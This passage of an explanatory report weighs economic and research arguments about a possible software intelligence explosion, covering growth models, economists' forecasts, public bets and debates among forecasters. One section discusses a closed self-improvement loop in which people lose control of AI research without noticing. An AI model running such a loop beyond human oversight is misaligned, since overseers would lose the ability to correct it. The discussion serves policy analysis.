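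Individual researchers have become more productive, but by most measures overall scientific progress has slowed. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, call this the "production-progress paradox". *How AI could slow scientific progress*, a post about their essay, reports that the numbers of publications and researchers have grown exponentially but breakthroughs have not kept pace. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI could widen the gap by encouraging scientists to produce too many papers and by worsening problems such as badly written research software.

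Narayanan suspects the same could happen in AI labs. If everyone uses the same or similar models, their ideas will become more alike. Labs can also see right away that their researchers are producing more, but real progress becomes clear only in retrospect, so they may pursue higher output instead of progress. In September 2026, he thought it was probably too early to tell whether this would hurt companies that rely on AI for research.

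The equations for an explosion already include part of the paradox. If ideas get harder to find, a larger number of researchers will make less progress per person, and β measures this effect. Treating the general slowdown of science as a further objection would count the same difficulty twice.

The point about similar ideas does strengthen the case for slow change, because similar ideas would lower λ, the benefit of a larger research effort at any one time. A million copies of one model might explore fewer directions than a much smaller group of people with different training and habits. Halving λ would halve r, so an estimate of 1.4 would drop to 0.7, too low for an explosion. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, and a lab could reduce it by using several different models or telling copies to pursue different approaches.

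### Does an AI lab have to wait for anyone?

A lab that uses AI for its own research can skip most of the later stages in Narayanan and Kapoor's framework. It needs no customers, regulatory approval or public adoption. Its staff are expert users, and it can reorganize much faster than a national industry. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists many obstacles to automating the economy, from court cases to old computer systems, but notes that they are less relevant to models improving themselves.

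*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, treats this as the main disagreement. The group expects AI to enter a self-improvement loop within 2 to 10 years, and thinks the resulting models will be so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about what AI cannot do will be irrelevant.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept a similar exception for misuse. In May 2026, they wrote that an attacker can cause harm with AI without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. A lab's researchers can also use AI without going through that process.

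Narayanan and Kapoor usually answer that progress inside a lab would still meet limits outside it. This is probably right about medicine, law and most jobs, but they could be right about slow diffusion even if a software intelligence explosion happened. If AI made ten years of progress in six months, as in Erdil's description of an explosion, most hospitals, courts and offices might still look much the same at the end of those six months.

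Two of their arguments do apply inside the lab. One is that the people who do the interstitial work would hold research back, though that depends on how small their share of the work becomes. The other is that AI needs feedback from real use to improve, which is plausible for an AI doctor or lawyer. But an AI that does AI research gets its real use in the lab, where researchers can test a training method by training a model with it.

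Labs can also buy some of the outside knowledge they need. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry, already worth about $10 billion, that hires experts in fields such as finance to build simulated workplaces with realistic documents, tasks and criteria for success. Labs buy thousands of these simulations to train their agents, and AI agents increasingly help with the process. So a lab can teach its models a profession's work before most of the profession has adopted AI. But the experts have to specify what counts as success, so the method suits the work that Narayanan already expects AI to take over, and may miss what is hard to specify.

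Narayanan and Kapoor have not said how far a lab could improve its software before it needed something from outside. It is also unclear whether the outside limits would stay the same. Reliability is the concern people cite most often about using AI agents, and it is at least partly a technical problem. A lab whose software improved very quickly might solve much of it, which would also speed up diffusion, though laws and clinical trials would remain as limits.

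### Full self-improvement as a target for regulation

Narayanan considers the human bottleneck a good thing because it keeps people in control of AI. He thinks they can stay in control without checking every task, as long as the process gives them enough opportunities to intervene and they keep investing in their own understanding. "Full RSI", a closed loop without people, could end that control. He calls full RSI arguably a "more important and tractable target for regulation" than thresholds for computing power, superintelligence or harm. He also welcomed OpenAI's statement that fully autonomous RSI was not happening and that developers should not pursue it until they could do so safely.

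This qualifies the 2025 guide's advice to worry less about how fast capabilities develop and concentrate on how people deploy them. A closed research loop would run inside a lab, possibly long before anyone deployed the result.

A rule against it would also share some features of the "extraordinary" government interventions that Kapoor and Narayanan criticized in May 2026. It would be precautionary, restricting companies before any harm occurred. But it would apply to the companies that ran the loop, not to toolmakers whose products other people misuse, and a legislature could pass it through the normal democratic process.

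Enforcement might be difficult. Regulators can measure computing power, although it is a crude guide to danger. A closing research loop would be harder to detect, because it may close gradually as people approve more and more work that they no longer have time to understand. A company could keep a person at every checkpoint and still lose control. Outsiders would need access to the lab to notice this, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

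## What do economists expect, and why?

Most economists expect AI to raise growth modestly over the next few decades, but few have estimated the probability of a software intelligence explosion. They usually forecast GDP or productivity instead. A low growth forecast does not by itself mean an explosion is unlikely, because an AI lab could improve its software enormously before total economic output changed much.

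Someone who forecasts slow growth until 2030 could still expect a software intelligence explosion in 2029. But someone who forecasts slow growth in 2050 must believe either that no explosion will have happened by then or that even vastly more capable AI would do little to raise output. Economists have a well-developed argument for the second belief.

### Weak links

Most products require many different tasks. A weak link is a task that limits total output because doing more of the others cannot make up for it. The economist Michael Kremer named his 1993 version of the idea after O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) attributes the two camps' disagreement about growth largely to how seriously economists take such bottlenecks.

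Suppose a company's output depends equally on design and assembly, both of which start at 1. Suppose also that σ, here the elasticity of substitution between the two tasks, is 0.5. Then

output = 2 ÷ (1/design + 1/assembly)

If AI does ten times as much design, output rises from 1 to about 1.8. With a thousand times as much, output rises to just under 2, and further increases add almost nothing until assembly improves.

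Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same reasoning to the US economy. (Charles Jones is the Stanford economist whose 1995 equation underlies most models of an intelligence explosion.) If AI did some tasks without limit and nothing else changed, output would grow by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of the economy's costs that those tasks account for.

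| Share of costs that AI automates without limit | Output at σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the share of software) | 1.02 times | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| One-third | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Half | 2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 100 | 7.2 | 3.2 |

Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for about a third of GDP. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, even unlimited cognitive work would then raise output by only 50%.

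The formula assumes that workers displaced by AI do not move to the remaining tasks. If displaced office workers became builders and nurses, they would add labor to the tasks that limit output, and output would rise further. The table therefore understates what the economy could gain over a decade or two.

Jones points to past technologies, which did not speed up growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of a recent Jones article, notes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet US income per person has grown by about 2% a year on average since the 1870s, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. This is good evidence that one very cheap input does not transform growth, but weaker evidence about AI that could do nearly every task, since no earlier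 technology could.

The weak-link argument about the whole economy also applies to compute inside an AI lab, where s becomes the share of research costs that AI can automate. At σ = 0.5, a lab that automated 90% of its research, with AI doing unlimited work on that part, would work ten times as fast. At σ = 0.3, it would have to automate about 99.5% to reach the same speed. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research costs, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could never automate more than a third of the total.

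### The forecast for 2040 and 2060

Jones and Tonetti also built a model of how automation spreads over time. Firms switch a task from people to machines when machines become cheaper. Machines improve faster than people, so each switch adds to later growth. Part of the extra output funds research, which improves the machines and leads firms to automate more tasks. This feedback loop is like the one in AI research but runs through the whole economy.

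In the January 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, output per person is only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than it would have been with constant growth. They called the paper very preliminary, and the numbers have since changed. The March version added a second scenario, in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Jones presented another set of results in a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026).

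| Version | Output above trend in 2040, if AI continues past patterns | Output above trend in 2060, same scenario | Growth rate in 2040, if the whole economy automates like computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 4% | 19% | Not modeled |
| March 2026 | 3% | 13% | 9.6% |
| May 2026 | 4% | 15% | 13.0% |

The first scenario has been fairly stable across versions. In the second, growth eventually explodes unless some essential tasks always need people. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060. But this scenario is an illustration of what faster automation could do, and it starts in 2020 with growth of more than 4% a year, about twice the actual long-run rate.

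Several assumptions keep growth slow in the first scenario.

Jones and Tonetti used a low elasticity, 0.5 in January and 0.3 in March. That change moved the model across the threshold for an explosion. With the January values, growth eventually becomes explosive, though a simplified calculation puts infinite income 178 years away. With the March values, growth slowly approaches a constant 19% a year. The forecasts for 2040 and 2060 changed much less, because crossing the threshold makes little difference for decades.

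Jones and Tonetti assume that automation will continue at its historical pace. To measure that pace, they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. By this method, machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in the January results. The method also leads them to project that the last tasks will be slow to automate, because it extrapolates from a century in which each machine was good at only a few things.

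The model does not include an extra boost to research from AI. In January, Jones and Tonetti tested the effect of adding a one-time 25% increase in research productivity from AI to the gains already in the model. This raised output in 2040 from 4% to 22% above trend, so a fairly small change in research made the gain more than five times as large.

The model's most important assumption for a software intelligence explosion is that, as automation proceeds, research always uses the same mix of people and machines as the rest of the economy. This rules out the scenario proponents expect, in which AI automates AI research while most other jobs remain unautomated. Because the 4% forecast assumes that this scenario will not happen, it cannot count as evidence against it.

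Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a different objection. The writer expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because general-purpose robots might match a typical worker around 2030. The remaining weak links would be things like energy supply, so the slow improvement of human labor would no longer limit growth. The writer discusses a version of the model with σ at only 0.2 and argues that even a value this low would stop mattering once machines could do the remaining tasks.

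This follows from the model, in which full automation also makes growth explode. The disagreement is about timing. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep doing some jobs, such as rewiring a renovated building or calming a confused dementia patient at night, for at least several decades. The critic thinks that by about 2030 AI will be better than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. That prediction relies on the large assumption that progress on cognitive benchmarks will carry over to physical work.

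Jones does not think slow growth justifies complacency. He expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. In the paper version of his talk, he adds that weak links may speed up the risks while slowing the benefits. Improving one link in a chain does little, but breaking one can do great damage, for instance if someone used AI to hack the financial system.

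### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, produced the best-known low estimate. His 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by a total of no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

The method relies on Hulten's theorem, a result about how small improvements add up across an economy. To a first approximation, the overall gain equals the share of tasks that AI affects, weighted by their cost, times the average cost saving on those tasks. Acemoglu started with estimates of which tasks AI could help with and kept only those where using it would be profitable within ten years. That left about 5% of tasks, according to OODA Loop's *A new look at the economics of AI*. With an average cost saving of about 14% on those tasks, the overall gain is roughly 0.7%. MIT's *What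 do we know about the economics of AI?* reports that Acemoglu's estimate for GDP is somewhat higher, at 1.1–1.6% over the decade.

The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on the two inputs. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same approach with different values and found a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Acemoglu's inputs came from early studies of AI as an assistant for writing and similar tasks, before agents could do long pieces of work alone.

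The estimate also leaves out gains from better science. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) objects that Acemoglu excludes these gains because they may not arrive within ten years, so the result could be misleading if many arrived in years ten to fifteen. The omission matters even more for an intelligence explosion, which would begin with faster research. The journal version, Acemoglu (2025), keeps the same method, and neither version estimates how likely AI is to accelerate its own development.

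### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, looked for signs that computing was about to make economic growth accelerate without limit. His paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first appeared in 2015 and was published in a journal in 2021.

The main issue was again substitution, or how easily computing can replace other inputs. If it can do so easily (σ above 1), its share of spending grows as it gets cheaper. Capital's share of income should then rise, and productivity growth should speed up. If σ is below 1, computing's share of spending falls as it gets cheaper, and its effect on growth fades. Nordhaus compared such predictions with US data and concluded that the singularity was not near.

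At least one of these signs is still missing. A chart in Jones's talk shows that the share of US output that goes to information technology stayed below 5% from 1985 to 2025. Businesses and households bought far more computing power, but its price fell so quickly that the share stayed small.

Nordhaus's tests can help identify an economy-wide acceleration, but they would probably detect a software intelligence explosion late because they rely on national statistics.

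### What economists said in the 2026 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, surveyed economists and others about AI and growth from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. The participants in its study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, were 69 leading economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organizations, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public.

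The participants estimated which of three scenarios would best match AI in 2030, and then forecast economic indicators for 2030 and 2050. In the moderate scenario, AI can run partly autonomous research laboratories and finish coding tasks that would take a person five days. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all software engineers and works at the level of a very capable chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

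On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and the moderate one 47%. The two add up to 61%, almost the same as the AI specialists' 62% and slightly above the superforecasters' 55%. These economists therefore expected slow growth for reasons other than a belief that AI would stop improving.

| Economists' median forecast of US GDP growth | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Given their own expectations for AI | About 2.5% a year | About 2.5% a year |
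| If the rapid scenario happens | 3.3% | 3.5% |

The 2030 figure for the rapid scenario comes from Wladawsky-Berger (2026). The abstract of the working paper, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, compares the 2.5% with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. So the economists expected AI to raise growth, but only to a rate within the historical range. The last full decade in which US growth exceeded 3.5% was 1992 to 2001.

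The economists gave reasons similar to those of other skeptics. Many noted that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity after they spread. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centers. Those who forecast the fastest growth tended to expect scientific breakthroughs.

The economists were much less certain about the rapid scenario, where their 80% interval for annual growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. If the remaining 20% is split evenly between higher and lower growth, they gave growth above 7% about a 10% chance even if AI advanced that fast. Explosive growth, at about 30% a year, would be even less likely.

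That seems too confident given how capable the scenario's AI is. If robots did nearly all industrial tasks faster than people, many of the weak links in today's economy would disappear. Growth of 3.5% is possible only if laws, energy, demand or the few remaining human tasks hold back almost everything else for 20 years. Economists may also have answered by comparing the scenario with earlier technologies, which were all much less capable.

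The 14% is the probability of the rapid scenario, not of a software intelligence explosion. AI could reach that scenario through larger data centers and ordinary research, without a runaway feedback loop. Conversely, an explosion in late 2029 might produce extraordinary software before anyone had built the robots the scenario describes. The survey ended before METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, so economists might now give a higher figure.

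### Economists who model explosive growth

Some economic models do predict an explosion. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments about whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does today, and gave three main reasons why it might. First, labor could grow along with the economy, as in Erdil and Barnett's later "general automation explosion". Second, the AI workforce could grow very quickly. Third, automating many jobs within a short period would itself cause a large jump in output.

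They then considered nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labor, but that high confidence was not justified.

In 2023, Besiroglu debated the same question in the magazine *Asterisk* with Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation. Clancy was more doubtful, emphasizing that some tasks might resist automation, that physical experiments take time, and that people and institutions can slow adoption. Besiroglu thought that an AI workforce that could keep growing would probably overcome such obstacles. He has argued for explosive economic growth while doubting that software alone would cause it.

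A review by the economists Trammell and Korinek supports this combination of views. They find that fully automating production would sharply raise growth under a wide range of assumptions. Automating research would accelerate this change, but might not be enough to cause it alone. This agrees with Erdil and Barnett, who used growth accounting and found that research explains only a modest part of past growth.

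Newer work gives automated research a larger role. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several kinds of research that help one another, such as software research and chip design. Higher output also pays for more research of every kind. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. A software feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could therefore still be part of an explosion.

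In one of their simulations, AI fully automates software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this conclusion if automation spreads quickly enough. The simulation begins with software research already automated, so it does not show when that will happen or how likely it is. It also covers a wider loop than a software intelligence explosion, because hardware improves and rising output pays for further research.

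Anton Korinek, who worked on both of these papers, also studied shorter-term possibilities with Jones and three others. Their study, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, describes three paths for the US economy.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects in practice | 4% | 12% | 30% |
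| GDP, compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate. The extreme scenario has a larger effect in four years than Jones and Tonetti's first scenario has by 2060, even though Jones co-wrote both papers and both models include weak links. The main difference is that the extreme scenario assumes faster automation. In it, AI affects about half of all cognitive work by 2030, and firms build 56% more capital than they would have without AI.

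Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and their model cannot produce an explosion driven by research. They set AI's capabilities in advance and treat any gains from recursive self-improvement as part of that assumption, so better ideas do not make AI more capable in the model. As a result, faster research leaves the economy's stock of ideas only 0.6% larger by 2030 in the extreme scenario. They acknowledge that their estimate of the effect on innovation is therefore probably too low.

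A few economists have studied the feedback loop inside AI research directly, for example in "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement". Their results depend on r and σ, which cannot be estimated from national growth statistics.

### Productivity and GDP in 2026

AI had not caused a clear acceleration in US productivity by late 2026. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years and only slightly above the 1.9% average for 1988–2022.

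GDP grew faster, at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). But quarterly growth varies a lot, and strong consumer spending contributed to that quarter's growth along with investment in AI.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had so far raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money was spent on imports. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brought the total to about 0.6%. These gains come from spending on AI and from shareholders' wealth, and they could disappear if the investment stopped. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large".

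These figures fit the cautious forecasts but do little to rule out the others. An effect as small as the one Acemoglu forecasts would be too small to detect in statistics that vary by whole percentage points from year to year. The three paths in Korinek and colleagues' study start from the same point in mid-2026, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027.

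## What have skeptics and proponents bet on and argued in public?

People on both sides of this debate have made at least ten public bets about AI, but none is about a software intelligence explosion. Each is on either what AI can do by a certain date or how fast the economy grows. Erdil, Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have made any of them, while Kokotajlo takes part through the AI Futures Project. Barnett has bet most often. He lost money betting against fast progress in AI and has since bet on explosive economic growth.

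In public conversations, Erdil and Kokotajlo had agreed by November 2026 that the chance of an explosion was high enough to need a plan, but they still disagreed about whether one was likely.

### Bets on what AI can do

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong gave a chance of more than 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded by offering to bet up to $1,000 against such short timelines. They listed seven milestones:

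- a score above 80% on every subject in the MMLU exam;
- a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, without a calculator;
- a score above 80% on competition-level programming problems;
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad;
- a training run that used about $1 billion worth of hardware or more than 10^30 operations;
- a robot that could load and unload a dishwasher at nearly human speed;
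- a self-driving Tesla that made less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They would win if no more than one of these happened. One person bet against them at even odds with a deadline of 1 January 2026. Another accepted worse odds in exchange for a deadline four years later.

Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, two years before the earlier deadline. They had underestimated AI, but they had also overestimated how hard the tests were. Barnett later called the bet "really bad in hindsight". He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult, then found that many of the problems were simple when he looked at them himself. A score of 80% on MMLU was also less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing gets 25%.

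The loss counts against their forecasts of AI capabilities but is weak evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Barnett had chosen benchmarks because people who expect a sudden takeoff and those who expect a gradual one should both expect AI to do well on them first. He said at the time that he did not believe in a fast takeoff and saw a huge gap between good benchmark scores and a transformed economy.

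In his next bet, Barnett took the optimistic side against Bryan Caplan, an economist who often bets on his predictions. Caplan explains in *AI Bet!* that ChatGPT had got a D on his labor economics midterm. Barnett bet that by 30 January 2029 an AI would get an A or A− on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms. Caplan thought at least 95% of new technologies that promise a great deal fail to deliver. A reader replied that someone who always predicts failure will be right 95% of the time but miss every technology that matters.

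An AI got its first A after three months. Caplan reports in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Barnett graded the model separately in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* and also gave it an A, but the margin was small, so he was not yet sure he would win the bet. By mid-2023, Caplan expected to lose it.

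In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, agreed on a harder test with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of an unfamiliar film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Three of the ten demand work at the level of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, so AI must manage at least one of those for Brundage to win. Another task is to turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, which looks much closer since Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis.

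Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. These odds are weak evidence of what either man believed, because each promised to donate his own stake whatever the result, and the loser gives up only the right to choose the charity. In an ordinary bet, such odds would suggest that Brundage was more than 90% confident. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters at one point gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

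The scenario *AI 2027* came with an invitation to bet. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page also offers $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast. A few weeks after the scenario was published in 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* announced two confirmed bets. Diego Basch bet that AI would not reach the "superhuman coder" level by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that by April 2028 *AI 2027* would look less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of events up to 2026.

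Kulveit's bet pays the project eight times its stake if the project wins, so the odds would be fair if *AI 2027* had an 11% chance of being as accurate as the older forecast. The writer of the announcement, who was part of the project, thought, unlike Kokotajlo, that the chance was lower, and said the team was "basically giving money away".

Basch's bet is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion, because AI that can do all research engineering is the scenario's first step toward one. But Basch could lose the bet and still be right to doubt an explosion, if research then ran short of chips or good ideas.

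### Bets on economic growth

Barnett has made two bets on explosive growth, both in 2023 and both at 4:1. Caplan writes in *Explosive Growth Bet* that Barnett wins one of them if world output rises 30% above its previous yearly peak in any year before 2043. Barnett's bet with Ted Sanders has the same condition, but he also wins if world energy consumption rises by 30%. The energy clause would help him if robots and data centers were spreading quickly but official output figures missed it.

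Barnett relies on the broad-automation argument. Caplan replied that permits, politics and supply problems would hold back growth. He asked how world output could "more than double in a year" when building permits alone can take a decade, though the bet requires only a 30% rise.

In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes his bet with Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky wins if world output in some year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Quadrupling output in 20 years requires growth of about 7% a year, far below the usual threshold for explosive growth. Caplan is the judge, and has agreed to count production that official statistics might leave out, such as factories that AI systems build in space for their own purposes.

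The largest bet is from August 2026. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its highest level up to a year before that quarter. The comparison is with the previous peak so that a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. "Per person" means per human, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population. The bettors have put no money in escrow and rely on one another's reputations.

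Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but considers the disagreement genuine. The bet's threshold is high enough that even the extreme scenario Korinek, Jones and their colleagues published a month later might not meet it. Total US output grows by 15.4% in 2030 in that scenario, which would put growth per person close to the threshold.

| Event | Stake that it happens | Stake that it does not | Fair if the chance is | Deadline |
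|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more of seven AI milestones | Tomás B., $500 | Barnett and Besiroglu, $500 | 50% | 1 January 2026 |
| Two or more of the same milestones | Nathan Helm-Burger, $1,500 | Barnett and Besiroglu, $500 | 75% | 1 January 2030 |
| AI gets an A on five of six midterms | Barnett, $500 | Caplan, $500 | 50% | 30 January 2029 |
| AI can do eight of ten tasks | Brundage, $20,000 | Marcus, $2,000 | 91% | End of 2027 |
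| Superhuman coder | AI Futures Project, $100 | Basch, $100 | 50% | End of 2028 |
| *AI 2027* is as accurate as the 2021 forecast | AI Futures Project, $100 | Kulveit, $800 | 11% | April 2028 |
| World output or energy use rises 30% in a year | Barnett, $1,000 | Sanders, $4,000 | 20% | 1 January 2043 |
| World output rises 30% in a year | Barnett, $500 | Caplan, $2,000 | 20% | 1 January 2043 |
| World output quadruples or halves | Karnofsky, $1,000 | Caplan, $5,000 | 17% | End of 2044 |
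| US output per person rises 15% in a year | MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen, $60,000 | Moll and Ho, $240,000 | 20% | End of 2033 |

The first two bets ended when Barnett and Besiroglu conceded. None of the other deadlines has passed.

The growth bets would settle the disagreement between Barnett and the economists, but not the one between Barnett and Kokotajlo. If robots and ordinary investment caused explosive economic growth in 2040, Barnett would win his bets without any software explosion. If a lab achieved ten years of software progress in six months during 2033, economic output might not reflect it before MacAskill's deadline.

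### Why a bet on an explosion is hard to write and collect

The AI Futures Project found that most of the bets people offered it came down to whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. The team wanted more variety, since it could bet on that question only so many times "before it gets boring", so it asked for conditional bets about what would follow if an explosion did occur.

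A workable bet needs a result that both sides can see. Software progress on a fixed stock of chips happens inside a company, which may keep the figures secret. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, found that reasonable analyses gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. A bet on a threefold speed-up could therefore end in an argument about statistics. Requiring a fixed stock of chips adds another problem, because labs keep buying chips and somebody would have to work out how much of the progress would have happened without the new ones.

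Public statistics make bets easier to check but create loopholes. The writer Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a bet that the US economy would still look fairly normal in February 2029. One of deBoer's conditions was that no occupational category would lose half its jobs. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, points out that a tiny category could decide the bet by shrinking from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. Apart from that loophole, Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning.

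Someone who expects an explosion may also expect to be dead or very rich afterwards, so winning a few thousand dollars would be of little use to them. Suppose a proponent puts the chance of an explosion at 50% but thinks a dollar would be worth only a fifth as much to them afterwards. They would need odds of 5:1 to break even, as would someone who put the chance at about 17% and valued money the same either way. The odds of a bet can therefore make a proponent look much less confident than they are. MacAskill's side may well believe the chance of 15% growth is far above the 20% that its odds imply.

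Bettors have tried several ways to keep the winnings from being worthless to the side that predicts drastic change. Caplan and Barnett set their stakes in shares of an index fund, because $2,000 would be a trivial sum if Barnett won. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes a bet in which the optimist pays first, so the pessimist can spend the money while it still has value. Caplan paid the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017, and Yudkowsky must repay a larger sum if humans are still living on the surface of the Earth on 1 January 2030. But the optimist has to trust the pessimist to repay years later, and this bet is about extinction, which an intelligence explosion would not necessarily cause.

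Long bets also tie up money that could be invested elsewhere. Helm-Burger put up $1,500 to win $500 by 2030, a return of less than 4% a year even if he was certain to win. Besiroglu proposed replacing long bets with a series of two-year contracts, which would reduce this problem but require the two sides to keep renewing them.

### Conversations from 2023 to 2025

In November 2023, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil compared their timelines in a dialogue on LessWrong. Their median estimates of the time until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs were 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil. Erdil later recalled, in a conversation with Barnett for Epoch AI, that each estimate was about three times the next shorter one.

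Erdil's median has since moved much further than Kokotajlo's. Erdil's 2023 estimate of 40 years implied 2063, but by November 2026 he expected full automation in 2040. Kokotajlo's original estimate of four years implied late 2027, and he still expects labs to automate AI research around then. The two milestones aren't identical, but the difference in wording can't explain a shift of more than 20 years in Erdil's forecast.

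The 2025 Epoch conversation was mainly about when US economic growth would exceed 5% a year. Erdil's median was at least 30 to 35 years away, about three times as far off as Barnett's. Barnett compared this gap to the one between himself and Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected much faster change. Erdil and Barnett agreed on much else. Both rejected economic models that rule out AI transforming the economy, as well as models in which human labor becomes worthless at once, and both doubted that the future had to be either utopia or extinction.

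Kokotajlo and Narayanan debated in Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (June 2025). According to the Limitless Podcast's summary, Kokotajlo thinks an intelligence explosion is approaching fast, while Narayanan thinks AI is a powerful technology that people can control and that will change society slowly. One theme was the difference between an AI system's capability, or what it can do, and its power, or how much influence it has over the world. Narayanan's argument depends on that difference, because people can decide how much authority to give a very capable system.

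Their two teams published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* that November. Kokotajlo and his co-authors accepted that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, that strong AGI might not arrive in the 2020s, and that AI might keep failing at mundane tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon, and that AI would probably master most existing benchmarks before long. Both sides said that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

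This agreement turned much of the dispute into one about facts. If Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI would break their framework, the remaining question is whether and when it will arrive, and automated AI research is the fastest route anyone has proposed. Neither team had to change its forecast to sign the statement, so signing brought them closer on what would happen if strong AGI arrived, but not on how likely it is.

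### Lambert, Denain and what the labs can see

In September 2026, Lambert, who writes about AI models, asked Epoch's Denain what OpenAI and Anthropic employees might be seeing that made them so worried. Denain did not consider the labs' published figures strong evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration was imminent, and doubted that their employees had any specific evidence that would justify far more alarm.

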